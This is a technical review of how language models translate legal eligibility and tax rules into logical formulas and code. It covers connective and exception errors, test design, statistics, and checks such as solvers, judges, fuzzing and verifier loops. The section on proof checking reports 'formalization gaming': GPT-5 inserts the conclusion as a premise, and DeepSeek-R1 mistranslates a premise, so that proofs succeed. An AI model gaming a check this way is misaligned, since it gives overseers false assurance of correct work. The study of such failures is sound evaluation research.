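- A resident who is over 65 but meets none of the other conditions should not qualify. The formula with "A or B" pays her.
- A resident who is over 65, has a low income, is not disabled and already receives another grant should not qualify. All three formulas with a faulty exception pay her.

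No smaller set would work, because the first three errors in the table have no wrong cases in common. To build such a set for another rule, the evaluator uses the solver to find where each suspected error gives a wrong result, then picks a few cases that cover all the errors.

The third case catches all three exception errors, but distinguishing them takes two more cases. A disabled resident who has another grant and meets neither of the other conditions gets paid if the exception is missing or coded as an alternative ground, but not if it is attached only to C. A resident who has another grant but meets none of the three conditions gets paid only if the exception is coded as an alternative ground.

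Software engineers have studied such errors for decades. Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, calls a swapped connective an operator reference fault, a wrong grouping an associative shift fault, and an omitted condition a missing condition fault. In the experiments Kuhn reviews, tests caught associative shift faults least often, although such results depend on which wrong groupings the tester introduces.

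Even a recognised testing standard can miss them. Under modified condition/decision coverage, a requirement for airborne software, the tests must show that each condition can change the result when the others stay fixed. A rule with *n* conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests. For the running rule, these five meet the standard:

| True conditions | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A, B | qualifies |
| A | does not qualify |
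| B | does not qualify |
| A, C | qualifies |
| A, C, D | does not qualify |

Yet code with either scope error, the wrong grouping or the exception attached only to C, passes all five tests. The standard requires tests to show that every condition affects the result, but not that the brackets are in the right place.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a more automatic way to find useful cases. A tool makes up to five faulty copies, or mutants, of a correct program, and a language model adds subtler ones when these aren't enough. Inputs for which a mutant and the correct program give different outputs show whether a specification is too permissive. For a connective test, the evaluator would choose the mutations deliberately, since random ones may not include a misplaced exception.

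The choice should also reflect the mistakes that programmers make. *Towards a better understanding of testing if conditionals* (Nath, Merkel and colleagues, 2012) classified corrections to "if" conditions in seven open-source programs. The most common faults were inside a single condition, such as a wrong threshold, followed by omitted conditions. This ranking supports including the dropped exception, but it also means that a test of connectives alone covers only some of the errors in real code.

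### Sorting the failures

Once the solver has rejected a formula, the evaluator looks for the smallest correction. A program tries every possible one-step edit to the model's formula, such as changing a connective, adding or removing a "not", moving a bracket, reversing a conditional or adding a missing condition. The solver then checks which edits produce a formula equivalent to the reference. The repair rules for the Bochum students' formulas work the same way, whereas the Udine researchers used single edits to turn correct formulas into wrong ones.

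Kim and colleagues provide a ready-made set of error labels, partly based on the work of Barker-Plummer and colleagues. The labels cover wrong connectives, negations, directions and scopes, as well as omitted premises and dropped conditions.

Some wrong formulas can be repaired in more than one way. If a model writes `not (A and B)` for "neither A nor B", the evaluator can change "and" to "or" or apply "not" to A and B separately. The first repair suggests a connective error and the second a scope error. To label such failures consistently, the evaluator can rewrite both the model's formula and the correct one, without changing their meaning, so that "not" applies only to single conditions. This error then counts as "or" for "and", which is how Killich and colleagues classify it.

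Correcting `base or D` takes two edits, changing "or" to "and" and adding "not". This error should have its own category, because it is the predictable result of using the textbook formula for "unless" as a definition.

The evaluator then counts the connectives that the model produced for each intended connective. Here is an invented example with 120 sentences of each kind:

| Intended | Model wrote "and" | Model wrote "or" | Model wrote XOR | Other error | Total |
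|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 100 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 120 |
| "or" | 6 | 105 | 7 | 2 | 120 |

This model translated 205 of the 240 sentences correctly (85%). Another model could have the same score with 12 errors in each direction between "and" and "or", and only the table would show the difference. Plain and negated sentences need separate tables, because a model that misreads only "neither" would otherwise seem to favour "or" everywhere.

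### Telling a bias from noise

The model in the example wrote "or" for "and" 18 times and "and" for "or" 6 times. If it had no bias, each of these 24 errors would be equally likely to be of either kind, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.02 (the two-sided exact p-value). This is fairly good evidence of a bias towards "or".

With half as many errors in the same proportion, 9 and 3, the p-value is about 0.15, which is weak evidence. The calculation also requires equal numbers of "and" and "or" sentences. With 60 "and" sentences and 20 "or" sentences, 18 and 6 errors would be a 30% error rate for both, which shows no bias.

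Because the sentences come in pairs, the evaluator can also use McNemar's test. It ignores pairs where the model got both sentences right or both wrong, and compares how many there are of each kind of mixed pair. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used simulations to find methods suited to small evaluations, and recommends the mid-p version of the test. If the 24 errors come from 24 different pairs, the mid-p test gives a p-value of about 0.015.

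A p-value doesn't show how strong the bias is. In the example, 75% of the confusions between "and" and "or" went towards "or", with a 95% Wilson interval from 55% to 88%, so the bias could be slight or very strong.

An evaluator who tests ten wordings separately at the 5% significance threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" bias even if none exists, assuming the tests are independent. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can choose one main comparison in advance, such as plain "and" against plain "or", and apply a stricter threshold to the rest.

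A perfect score needs an error bar too. A model with a true error rate of 3% would still get 100 independent items right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 items can't rule out a rate near 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 items with no errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bar shrinks to zero after a perfect score, which wrongly suggests certainty. They and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval, which extends up to 3.7% for no errors in 100 items. Both also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, are unreliable for small tests.

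Strong models make so few errors that the direction of those errors is hard to measure. At an error rate of 2%, it takes about 1,200 sentences to collect 24 errors. Using more of the variants that cause errors, such as negated or deeply nested sentences, may reduce the number of sentences needed, provided that each variant still has an "and" and an "or" version. The result then applies to difficult sentences, not to rules in general.

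### Separating misreading from miscoding

A model that writes `A or B` for "A and B" may have misread the rule, or it may have read it correctly and written the wrong code. To tell which, the evaluator gives the model the same rule in a separate conversation and asks it to decide a case where "and" and "or" give different answers, such as whether a resident who is over 65 but meets none of the other conditions qualifies. If the model correctly rejects her but its code approves her, the mistake probably arose in writing the code. If both approve her, the model probably misread the rule.

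A single verdict is weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time. The three cases chosen for the running rule are stronger evidence. A wrong verdict with correct code suggests that the model interpreted the rule correctly but applied it badly.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) provides some evidence that a model can understand a task and still code it wrongly. The paper examines failures on tasks where a smaller and a larger model got different results. In 21.3% of these failures, the reasoning was sound but the code didn't match it. Typical causes were missing imports and inconsistent variable names. Such mistakes often stop a program from running, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model understands a connective but writes the wrong one in code that still runs.

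A paraphrase can also help if it doesn't repeat the connective. The evaluator might ask the model to describe, without using "and" or "or", everyone who qualifies. But paraphrases can hide small differences. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) had a model translate formulas back into English and compare the translations with the original clause by clause. In one example, a faulty formula got a perfect score, although it failed when a program inserted an empty value into a list. A question about that case would have exposed the error.

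Grading paraphrases takes judgment, and many evaluators would give the job to a language model. Arawjo found that significance tests on a model's raw grades can produce false findings even when the grades agree closely with people's. On rating scales, the risk was highest at agreement levels that researchers usually call "almost perfect". Evaluators should therefore have people grade a random sample of the paraphrases and use those grades to correct the model's. Case verdicts avoid the problem because a program can check a yes-or-no answer.

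### Fresh items and repeated runs

A model may have seen a published sentence with its correct formula during training, so the evaluator should write new sentences and keep some private for later tests. The test should also include a few published sentences alongside new ones with the same structure. If the model does much better on the published ones, it may be remembering the answers.

A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues ran every problem three times. In one part of the study, GPT-5 had to prove a conclusion from premises it had already translated. It added a premise of its own in at least one run on 88 problems, but on 73 of those it did so in only one or two of the three runs.

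Overall scores can be stable across runs. In Maji's experiment, the agreement rate was 59.3%, and it averaged 58.8% over three runs. The model may still fail on different sentences each time, so the evaluator should record how often it gets each one wrong. Failure on every run points to a consistent misreading, while occasional failure may mean the sentence is close to the limit of what the model can handle.

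Five answers to each of 20 sentences still count as only 20 items in the statistics, and variants of one rule are not fully independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests even the standard correction for grouped data gives unreliable error bars. A cautious approach is to combine all the answers for one rule into a single result, such as whether the errors leaned towards "and" or "or", before testing for a bias.

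Results should include the test date and the exact model version, as Kim and colleagues do with `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. A product's behaviour can change within weeks under the same name, as Claude Opus 4.6's did between March and April 2026.

### Giving the same items to people

A test can show whether models share human errors only if people and models answer the same questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found 146 papers that compare models with people and 305 that don't.

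*CogGym* (2026) describes a system that turns one description of an experiment into both a web page for people and a prompt for models. People and models get the same instructions, material and answer options, and the system stores all the answers in one format. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that they should also get the same examples and tools. If the models can see a list of conditions or run code, the people should be able to too.

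Most people can decide whether a resident qualifies, so everyone can give case verdicts. Only people trained in logic or programming also write the logical formulas. Each person should see only one sentence of a pair, because seeing both would draw attention to the connective. For the same reason, each sentence is given to a model in a new conversation.

The choice of human participants depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a study of how the public reads "or" and "unless". The evaluator should instead recruit programmers and lawyers who turn rules into code if the question is whether a model could replace them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them,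 how much time they had and any important differences between their test and the model's.

The evaluator then makes the same table of intended and produced connectives for people and for each model, with separate rows for wordings such as "only if" and "neither". The figures should be shares of all answers, not just the wrong ones. People and a model share an error pattern if the same wordings are hard for both and the errors go in the same direction. Similar totals are weak evidence of this, because both could get 10% of the sentences wrong while people mostly fail on "only if" and the model on nested exceptions.

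Before drawing conclusions, the evaluator should check that the new format still produces known human errors. *CogGym* allows for this by repeating earlier experiments with new participants. Here, the evaluator can test "only if", which logic students often translate as a conditional in the wrong direction or as a biconditional. If logic students no longer make these mistakes, the vocabulary list or the instructions may have made the task easier, and a model's success on the same sentences would be weak evidence that it avoids human errors.

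## Writing and checking a translation so that connective errors surface

A test like the one just described measures how often a model makes connective errors, but it doesn't show whether a particular program contains one. The people responsible for an agency's program still have to choose a target language, a translation method and a way to check the result.

### One formula, or a rule with separate exceptions

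The running rule fits into one Boolean formula, `((A and B) or C) and not D`, which a solver can check easily. Longer laws are harder to write this way because statutes usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. A translator who writes a single formula has to merge these separate provisions and edit the formula after every amendment.

Catala keeps them apart. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, describe a language in which each definition can override another. The running rule could consist of three definitions:

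| Definition | Overrides | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | nothing | always | does not qualify |
| grant rule | default | `(A and B) or C` | qualifies |
| other-grant exception | grant rule | `D` | does not qualify |

The program tries the exceptions to a definition before the definition itself. If exactly one exception gives a result, the program uses that result. If none does, it checks the definition's own condition.

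A resident who is over 65, has a low income and already receives another grant does not qualify, because the other-grant exception applies. Without the other grant, the exception gives no result, so the grant rule applies and she qualifies. A healthy 40-year-old with no grant meets neither condition, so the default applies.

If two exceptions to the same definition apply, the program stops with a conflict error. Suppose a programmer forgets to give the other-grant exception priority over the grant rule, so both override only the default. The program then stops for any resident who meets the base conditions and has another grant. A flat formula without the exception would pay her without raising an error.

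This safeguard can also cause a conflict between rules that give the same result. If a programmer writes one rule for elderly residents on low incomes and another for disabled residents, a resident who meets both conditions causes a conflict under the 2021 design. Joining the two conditions with "or" in a single rule avoids this. However, Catala, like Python, does not detect a wrong connective or misplaced bracket inside a condition.

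Catala also makes it easier for a lawyer to review the code, because each paragraph of law stands directly above its translation. Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate this with the US tax rule on profits from selling a home. A married couple can exclude up to $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the residence requirement, and neither has recently used the exclusion for another sale. In simplified form, the code is:

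`(owned_1 or owned_2) and (lived_1 and lived_2) and not sold_1 and not sold_2`

A lawyer can compare "either", "both" and "neither" with the connectives one at a time. The lawyers who helped design Catala's syntax confirmed that its long keywords made it more readable, and the team found a bug in the official French family benefits program while translating the law. These findings support the layout, but they don't show whether lawyers catch more misplaced exceptions in Catala than in other languages.

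Sileno and Marino's *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs* lists 13 languages and frameworks for norms and contracts, including several others that can keep exceptions visible. Logical English programs are written in restricted English sentences, so the rule in the running example would end with "and it is not the case that the resident receives another grant". In a defeasible logic, one rule concludes that the resident qualifies, another concludes that a resident with another grant does not, and a priority between them decides which prevails.

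A model may be worse at writing these languages than Python. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala in 88.8% of cases in Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger's *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025). In *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024), documentation and better prompts helped more Catala programs compile, but the models still had many difficulties with the tax rules themselves. Newer models probably write better Catala, but valid syntax doesn't show that an exception overrides the right rule. A team that prefers Python can copy the layout by writing one named function for each provision, as Legalese recommends for L4.

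### Translating in one step or from the top down

In the simplest method, a model reads the whole rule and writes the whole formula. NL2Logic, the system by Putra and colleagues, builds the formula as a tree instead. The model first decides whether a sentence makes a single claim, contains "all" or "some", or joins several claims. If the sentence joins claims, the model names the outermost connective, rewrites each part as a separate sentence and repeats the process on each one. An ordinary program then converts the finished tree into solver code.

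For the running example, the first step should separate the exception from everything before it. The next should split the two routes at "or", and the last should split age and income at "and". A reviewer who sees these steps can tell immediately what the exception covers. But a wrong first split makes the whole tree wrong, and NL2Logic has no operator for "unless", so the model has to express the exception with other connectives.

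Putra and colleagues report an average gain of 31% in the share of correct conclusions over grammar-constrained decoding, which lets a model produce only symbols that keep the formula grammatical. They tested 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on FOLIO and on LogicNLI, a dataset with simpler sentences. Their published scores show average gains of 12 percentage points on FOLIO and 23 on LogicNLI, so it is unclear how they arrived at 31%.

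Much of the gain probably came from valid syntax. With grammar-constrained decoding, Qwen-2.5-7B produced valid formulas only 1% of the time, so it could get few conclusions right. The two models that did best with the baseline on FOLIO got worse with NL2Logic. Gemma-2-27B, for example, fell from 61% to 40%.

The method looks better on ProofWriter, another reasoning dataset. When Putra and colleagues added NL2Logic to an existing reasoning system, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 40% to 91%, counting only formulas that ran. Top-down translation may help small models with simple sentences, but there is little reason to expect the same gain from a current model on a statute.

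### Repairing a program with worked cases

There is stronger evidence for feedback from worked cases. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and instructions into programs with one function for each computed box. They compared three methods: writing the program in one pass, revising it after running it (self-debugging), and their own method, box-by-box repair. Box-by-box repair compares every box with tax returns that people have completed, and the model rewrites only the functions that gave wrong values.

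The researchers then tested the finished programs on new returns by accountants. The table gives the share of returns with no errors:

| Model | One pass | Self-debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |

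Both kinds of feedback helped all six models, but box-by-box repair beat self-debugging only for GPT-5.5. A seventh model, the small Qwen 3.6 8B, got no return fully right with any method.

The paper's abstract contrasts the 100% with 66% for "the most advanced LLM", which is GPT-6's score when it worked out the returns itself with web search. GPT-6 scored 95% when it wrote a program in one pass.

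The test set has 51 returns, but the percentages in the table imply that each program was scored on 40. A program that fails on 7% of returns would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 40 right. Han and colleagues note that agreement on a finite set of cases doesn't prove that a program is right for every taxpayer. A wrong connective stays hidden unless the test includes a return for which the wrong and right connectives give different results.

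### Translating the code back into prose

Reviewers who can't read code may ask a model to translate it back into English so they can compare it with the original rule. This can reveal a missing exception, but it can also hide an error, because English is often ambiguous where code is precise. The correct formula for the running rule and the faulty `(A and B) or (C and not D)` could both be translated as "over 65 with a low income, or disabled, unless she receives another grant". A reviewer checking the faulty code would see the original rule and approve the code.

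The model can also make new errors when it translates the code back into English. In *FOL2NS*, Jia (2026) trained T5-large, a small model older than ChatGPT, to turn formulas into English. It often translated exclusive "or" as plain "or", and fewer than half of its sentences for complex formulas fully kept the logical structure. If the original rule says "or" but the code wrongly uses XOR, this kind of error makes the English match the rule and hides the mistake in the code.

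One of Jia's own examples confuses "not both" with "neither". The formula contains `(not lives in the zone) or (not thoughtful)`, but the English version describes a chef who "neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful". The model was trained on FOLIO, where some reference formulas have the same error. Current models should do much better than T5-large, so these results show what can go wrong rather than how often it happens now.

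Similar prose doesn't guarantee similar structure either. Sileno and Marino had models translate 48 short scenarios into a formal notation for permissions and duties (ODRL or DCPL), back into English, and then into the same notation again. For GPT-5-mini, the prompt that produced the closest match between the two formal versions also produced the poorest match between the two English texts.

Liu and colleagues measured how well several checks of this kind separate correct formulas from faulty ones. They used AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their clause-by-clause comparison scored 0.659, and a model that judged the formula directly, without a back-translation, scored 0.622.

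A back-translation reveals more if it lists each group of people who qualify, with all the conditions for that group. For the correct code, the list is "residents over 65 with a low income and no other grant" and "disabled residents with no other grant". If the code wrongly applies the exception only to disabled residents, the words "and no other grant" are missing from the first group.

### Using a second model as judge

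A second model can also compare the rule with the code and flag translations for people to review. Brunello and colleagues tested this in their audit of FOLIO and MALLS. The model receives a sentence, the vocabulary and a formula, and answers "yes", "no" or "?". It uses "?" when it is unsure or the sentence has several defensible readings. If the answer is "no" or "?", the model also proposes a new formula.

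Gemma wrongly marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as incorrect. With the model's help, people had to review about 20% of the FOLIO entries and about 5% of the MALLS entries to reach 90% accuracy. Without it, they would have had to review more than 76%.

In FOLIO, 57.5% of the entries were correct at the start, so correcting another 20% by hand gives at most 77.5%. The rest of the improvement must come from formulas that the model rewrote and nobody reviewed. An accuracy of 90% may be acceptable for a training set but not for a benefits program, where one rule in ten would be faulty.

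The 3% figure also covers only false alarms. A judge that approved every formula would have no false alarms and catch no errors. A judge is least useful when it misreads a rule the same way the translator did, and the overlap between GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen3-8B's failures on the Grade Grinder sentences suggests this can happen.

It is therefore safer for the second model to translate the rule without seeing the first formula. A solver can then compare the two formulas and return a case where they differ.

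### Fuzz testing and questions to the user

Fuzz testing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Liu and colleagues use it in Monty, a tool that turns English descriptions of Java methods into assertions, conditions a program can check as it runs.

Monty first prompts a model for several versions of an assertion and discards those that don't compile. It then uses fuzz testing to sort the rest into assertions that hold for the Java code and assertions that fail. From each group, it keeps the one that best matches the English, if the match is good enough. If two candidates remain, it looks for an input on which they differ and prompts the user to choose the right result, a step called active learning.

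On the main set of 416 tasks, the open model GPT-oss got 85.3% right at the first attempt. With the same model, Monty got 92.8% of the answers it returned right. On a subset of 96 tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 88.5% to 95.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% with Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the rise comes from Monty withholding doubtful answers. On these tasks, it produced only two more correct assertions than GPT-5.5 alone and one more than Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

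The results provide little evidence about how well the questions to users work. In the main set, Monty asked a question when at least one of its two candidates was correct only nine times with each of two models. It then chose correctly all nine times with GPT-oss and seven times with Qwen2.5-Coder. The "user" was a program that already had the reference formula, whereas a real user might hesitate or answer wrongly.

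Monty can test assertions against existing Java code, but a new law usually has no trusted program to test against. A team can instead run two independent translations on the same generated inputs and ask a lawyer about any case where the results differ. But if both translations attach an exception to the same wrong part of the law, no input will reveal the error.

Models may also "correct" a rule that looks odd. GPT-oss got only 54.5% of first attempts right on 66 deliberately wrong or misleading assertions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid. A legislature can intend an unusual "or", so a lawyer should check surprising rules even when both translations agree.

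### Repeating the check in a loop

A model can revise its translation until the checks pass. In *Code-as-Auditor*, GPT-5 writes code for one legal provision at a time. The code has separate parts for when the provision applies, what it requires and how it affects other provisions. Exceptions go in the last part, which keeps each exception linked to the rule it limits.

A verifier then gives the code up to five points on each of five criteria:

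- each new variable is necessary
- each condition is concrete enough for a yes-or-no answer
- the code follows the hierarchy of the regulation
- the logic matches the text and handles missing facts
- the code is valid

The generator uses the scores and comments to write a new version. A wrong "and" or "or" should lower the score for logic, but only if the verifier notices it.

The F1 score, which falls when a system misses violations or reports false ones, improved for about ten rounds and then got worse. By round 14, it had dropped by 12.7 points for the GDPR and 16.3 points for South Korea's privacy law. Without the loop, the programs had syntax errors and scored zero, so the experiment can't show how many wrong connectives the loop repaired. The researchers acknowledge that the loop doesn't certify that the code preserves the law's meaning.

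Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, explain how such a loop can damage a correct translation. If a check wrongly rejects the correct version, the model keeps editing it and can introduce an error that no check covers or that the relevant check misses. A loop may also accept a version with a known change in meaning because that version comes closer to satisfying a proof checker. Broad advice in a prompt can do similar harm. For example, the warning about chains of exceptions made Claude Opus 4.6 too lenient.

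Xu and colleagues also prove how much difference an extra check can make. Let *c* be the share of rules for which the loop returns a correct formula, and *w* the share for which it returns a wrong formula that passed every check. The new check rejects a share *f* of those correct formulas and misses a share *m* of the wrong ones. If the model would produce the same sequence of versions either way, the new share of wrong formulas, *w*′, lies within these limits:

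`m × w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c × f`

Suppose a loop returns correct formulas for 80% of rules and wrong ones for 10%. A new judge rejects 3% of the correct formulas and misses 40% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong formulas could then fall to 4%, or rise to 12.4% if the loop discards correct formulas and later accepts wrong replacements. A team should therefore keep every version and examine the reason for each rejection before letting the model continue.

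### Why a valid proof is not enough

Some systems translate rules into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formulas, but the formulas may still misstate the text. If a model writes `((A or B) or C) and not D` for the running rule, Lean will accept a proof that a wealthy 70-year-old with no other grant qualifies.

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit this gap. They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible when a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended it.

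When the models translated and proved each problem in one pass, 87% to 99% of their Lean code compiled. The researchers found no systematic gaming. When the models were told to prove a conclusion that didn't follow, they usually reported failure.

The results changed when the models had to finalize the translation before writing the proof. GPT-5 then added premises of its own 107 times over the three runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed further, the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it mistranslated some of the original ones.

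In one problem, one premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further fact linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but then added the conclusion as another premise, although it still gave "uncertain" as its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last summer Olympics, which made the proof trivial.

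Comparing the formulas before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's mistake, which was there from the start. The model used as judge also failed to detect that mistake.

Connective errors can go undetected in the same way. Writing "or" instead of "and" between the conditions for a benefit, or dropping an exception, lets more people qualify, so more proofs can succeed. A failed proof is more informative because it may mean that the translation has an "and" that should be "or", but it may also mean that the conclusion doesn't follow from the rule.

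A translation can pass a proof checker and still be unfaithful to its source. In Xu and colleagues' results on e-SNLI, a set of everyday reasoning problems, one method's translations passed the checker 99.7% of the time, but a model judged only 66.3% to be faithful.

### Matching the check to the error

| Check | Connective errors it can reveal | Connective errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| compiler or grammar | missing brackets that make the code invalid | every wrong connective or scope in valid code |
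| Catala's conflict error | an exception without priority over its rule | "and" for "or", or wrong grouping, inside a condition |
| worked cases | any error that changes a result in the set | errors that affect only other cases |
| translation back into prose | a dropped exception, or a plain swap of "and" and "or" | XOR for "or", "not both" for "neither", wrong scope |
| second model as judge | errors that the judge doesn't share | misreadings common to both models |
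| two translations and a solver | every difference in logic between the two | errors that both contain |
| fuzz testing against existing code | a connective that makes the rule conflict with the code | the same error in both, or a difference that no generated input reaches |
| generator and verifier loop | errors that the verifier notices | errors that the verifier misses, including new ones from later edits |
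| valid proof | a rule too strict to prove an expected result | "or" for "and" between conditions, or a dropped exception |

A lawyer who settles the differences between two translations should do so without seeing the code. The lawyer should also decide a few cases on which the translations agree, chosen to expose likely errors, in case both models misread the rule in the same way.

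## Training models to keep a rule's logical structure

Training is meant to prevent wrong connectives, whereas the checks described so far look for them after a model has written them. What the model learns depends on the training signal, the measure of success that developers use to adjust the model. Most training for translation into logic has used signals that only loosely reflect whether the connectives are right.

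### Imitating reference formulas

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) fine-tuned six open models of 220 million to 32 billion parameters. They combined MALLS with another dataset, Willow, to get 49,950 English sentences paired with formulas, and kept 9,990 of these for testing.

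During training, the model reads a sentence and is adjusted to make each next token of the reference formula more likely. Training gives connectives no extra weight, so writing "or" for "and" counts no more than an error in a condition's name. Vossel and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check whether a model's formula was equivalent to the reference, but only to score the finished models.

The best model, Flan-T5-XXL, wrote an equivalent formula for 38.8% of the test sentences. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, did so for 18.2%. Many formulas failed only because the model had named a condition differently. When a program matched names with similar spellings, the scores rose to 54.8% and 29.1%.

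In another experiment, each sentence came with a list of the conditions in its reference formula, sorted alphabetically so that their order didn't reveal the formula's structure. With this list, Flan-T5-XXL got 70.3% of the formulas right. Adding unneeded conditions from five other formulas lowered this only to 69.1%. But when the model had to predict the list before writing the formula, it got 28.3% right.

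Vossel and colleagues conclude that choosing the conditions is the main difficulty and that models handle logical structure well. Their experiments support the claim about conditions better than the claim about structure. Even with the right conditions, about 30% of the formulas failed, and the scores don't separate wrong connectives from other mistakes or from faulty reference formulas. Brunello and colleagues found errors in 42% of the MALLS formulas they checked, and a model that reproduces such an error is scored as correct.

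Faulty references can also teach faulty connectives. MALLS translates "A pineapple is a fruit with spiky skin" as:

`there is an x such that pineapple(x) and fruit(x) and spiky skin(x)`

This uses "and" where the sentence needs "if". One of the fine-tuned models nevertheless wrote the correct formula:

`for every x, if pineapple(x), then fruit(x) and spiky skin(x)`

Vossel and colleagues credit Willow, which translates such sentences correctly. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on MALLS alone.

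### Distilling an instruction into a small model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to correct particular translation errors. On ProverQA, a set of logic problems, its main student, Qwen3-1.7B, dropped an exclusive "or" or replaced it with an inclusive one in 30.9% of translations.

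The training works as follows:

1. The student translates a problem into formulas.
2. The teacher receives the same problem with some extra text that the student doesn't see.
3. At each point in the student's translation, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The extra text is either the set of reference formulas for that problem or a short instruction that stays the same for every problem. One instruction is to translate an exclusive-or relationship as XOR rather than "or". Another is to put brackets around any "and" or "or" next to a conditional, and a third is to use one fixed name for each condition.

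A solver then worked out a verdict from the student's formulas. The student attempted each problem eight times, and the score is the chance that four attempts drawn from the eight all give the right verdict. The table shows the change in this score, in percentage points, compared with distillation without extra text. Each cell lists the result for a teacher with 4 billion parameters first, then for one with 8 billion.

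| Extra text for the teacher | Trained and tested on ProverQA | Trained on ProofWriter, tested on ProverQA |
|---|---|---|
| reference formulas | +8.8 / +3.2 | −14.2 / −13.8 |
| XOR instruction | +5.7 / +3.9 | −0.5 / −2.5 |
| brackets instruction | +5.3 / +0.3 | +0.5 / −0.6 |
| one name per condition | +13.0 / +3.3 | +4.4 / +3.3 |

Reference formulas helped on the dataset the student had trained on but hurt on the other. The instruction about names did best overall. ProofWriter contains no exclusive "or", so students trained on it could not practise the XOR instruction.

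It is hard to tell how much the XOR instruction improved the student's handling of connectives itself. After training on ProverQA with this instruction and the smaller teacher, the student also gained 6.0 points on ProofWriter, where XOR never occurs. Each model was trained only once, so differences of a few points may be chance. The paper's main breakdown of errors leaves out the XOR instruction, but it shows that with the smaller teacher, XOR errors fell by 20.6 points after training with reference formulas and by 4.9 points after training without extra text.

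For legal rules, it also matters whether training pushes a model toward inclusive or exclusive "or". ProverQA rewards exclusive "or" where its reference formulas have it, but an "or" between qualifying conditions is normally inclusive. A student model that learned to write XOR more readily could produce code that refuses residents who meet both conditions.

### Training a checker on deliberate errors

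Researchers have also trained models to repair faulty formulas. In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced MALLS, Yang, Xiong and colleagues introduced errors into correct formulas by changing connectives or by adding or deleting negations, then trained a model called LogicLLaMA to undo the changes. The model tended to "correct" formulas that were already right when only about 10% of the training examples needed no correction, so the researchers raised that share to 20%.

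Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs*, trained small verifiers to check the first-order logic formulas that LLaMA-2 13B produced. Given a sentence and a formula, a verifier learned to output either "correct" or a repaired formula. For the FOLIO dataset, the training data included formulas with misplaced quantifiers or missing brackets, along with the translation model's mistakes.

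The verifiers raised the share of correct FOLIO verdicts from 32.0% to 37.4%, a gain of 11 problems out of 203, but only when the formula verifier ran after the translator had finished. When it ran after each formula, accuracy fell to 29.6%, since a bad repair could cause errors in the translation of the next sentence. The deliberate errors for ProofWriter included swapping "and" with the conditional, but the published list does not include swapping "and" with "or".

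In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a much more detailed checker for mathematical statements in Lean. They sorted errors into 28 types, including misuse of connectives, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce errors of these types into 17,825 correct formalizations. They discarded statements that didn't compile, had the model check each error's label, and kept 52,521 faulty statements.

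The training again uses imitation. The checker reads the original text and the Lean statement and learns to reproduce a four-part diagnosis: whether the statement is faithful, the type of error, its location and a corrected version. The table compares the trained 8-billion-parameter model with the model it started from and with the strongest general model on most of these tasks. The first two rows are F1 scores and the others are accuracies.

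| Task | Qwen3-8B before training | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | FormalRx-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithful or faulty | 0.833 | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| type of error | 0.155 | 0.475 | 0.709 |
| location | 0.398 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| correction | 0.458 | 0.714 | 0.729 |

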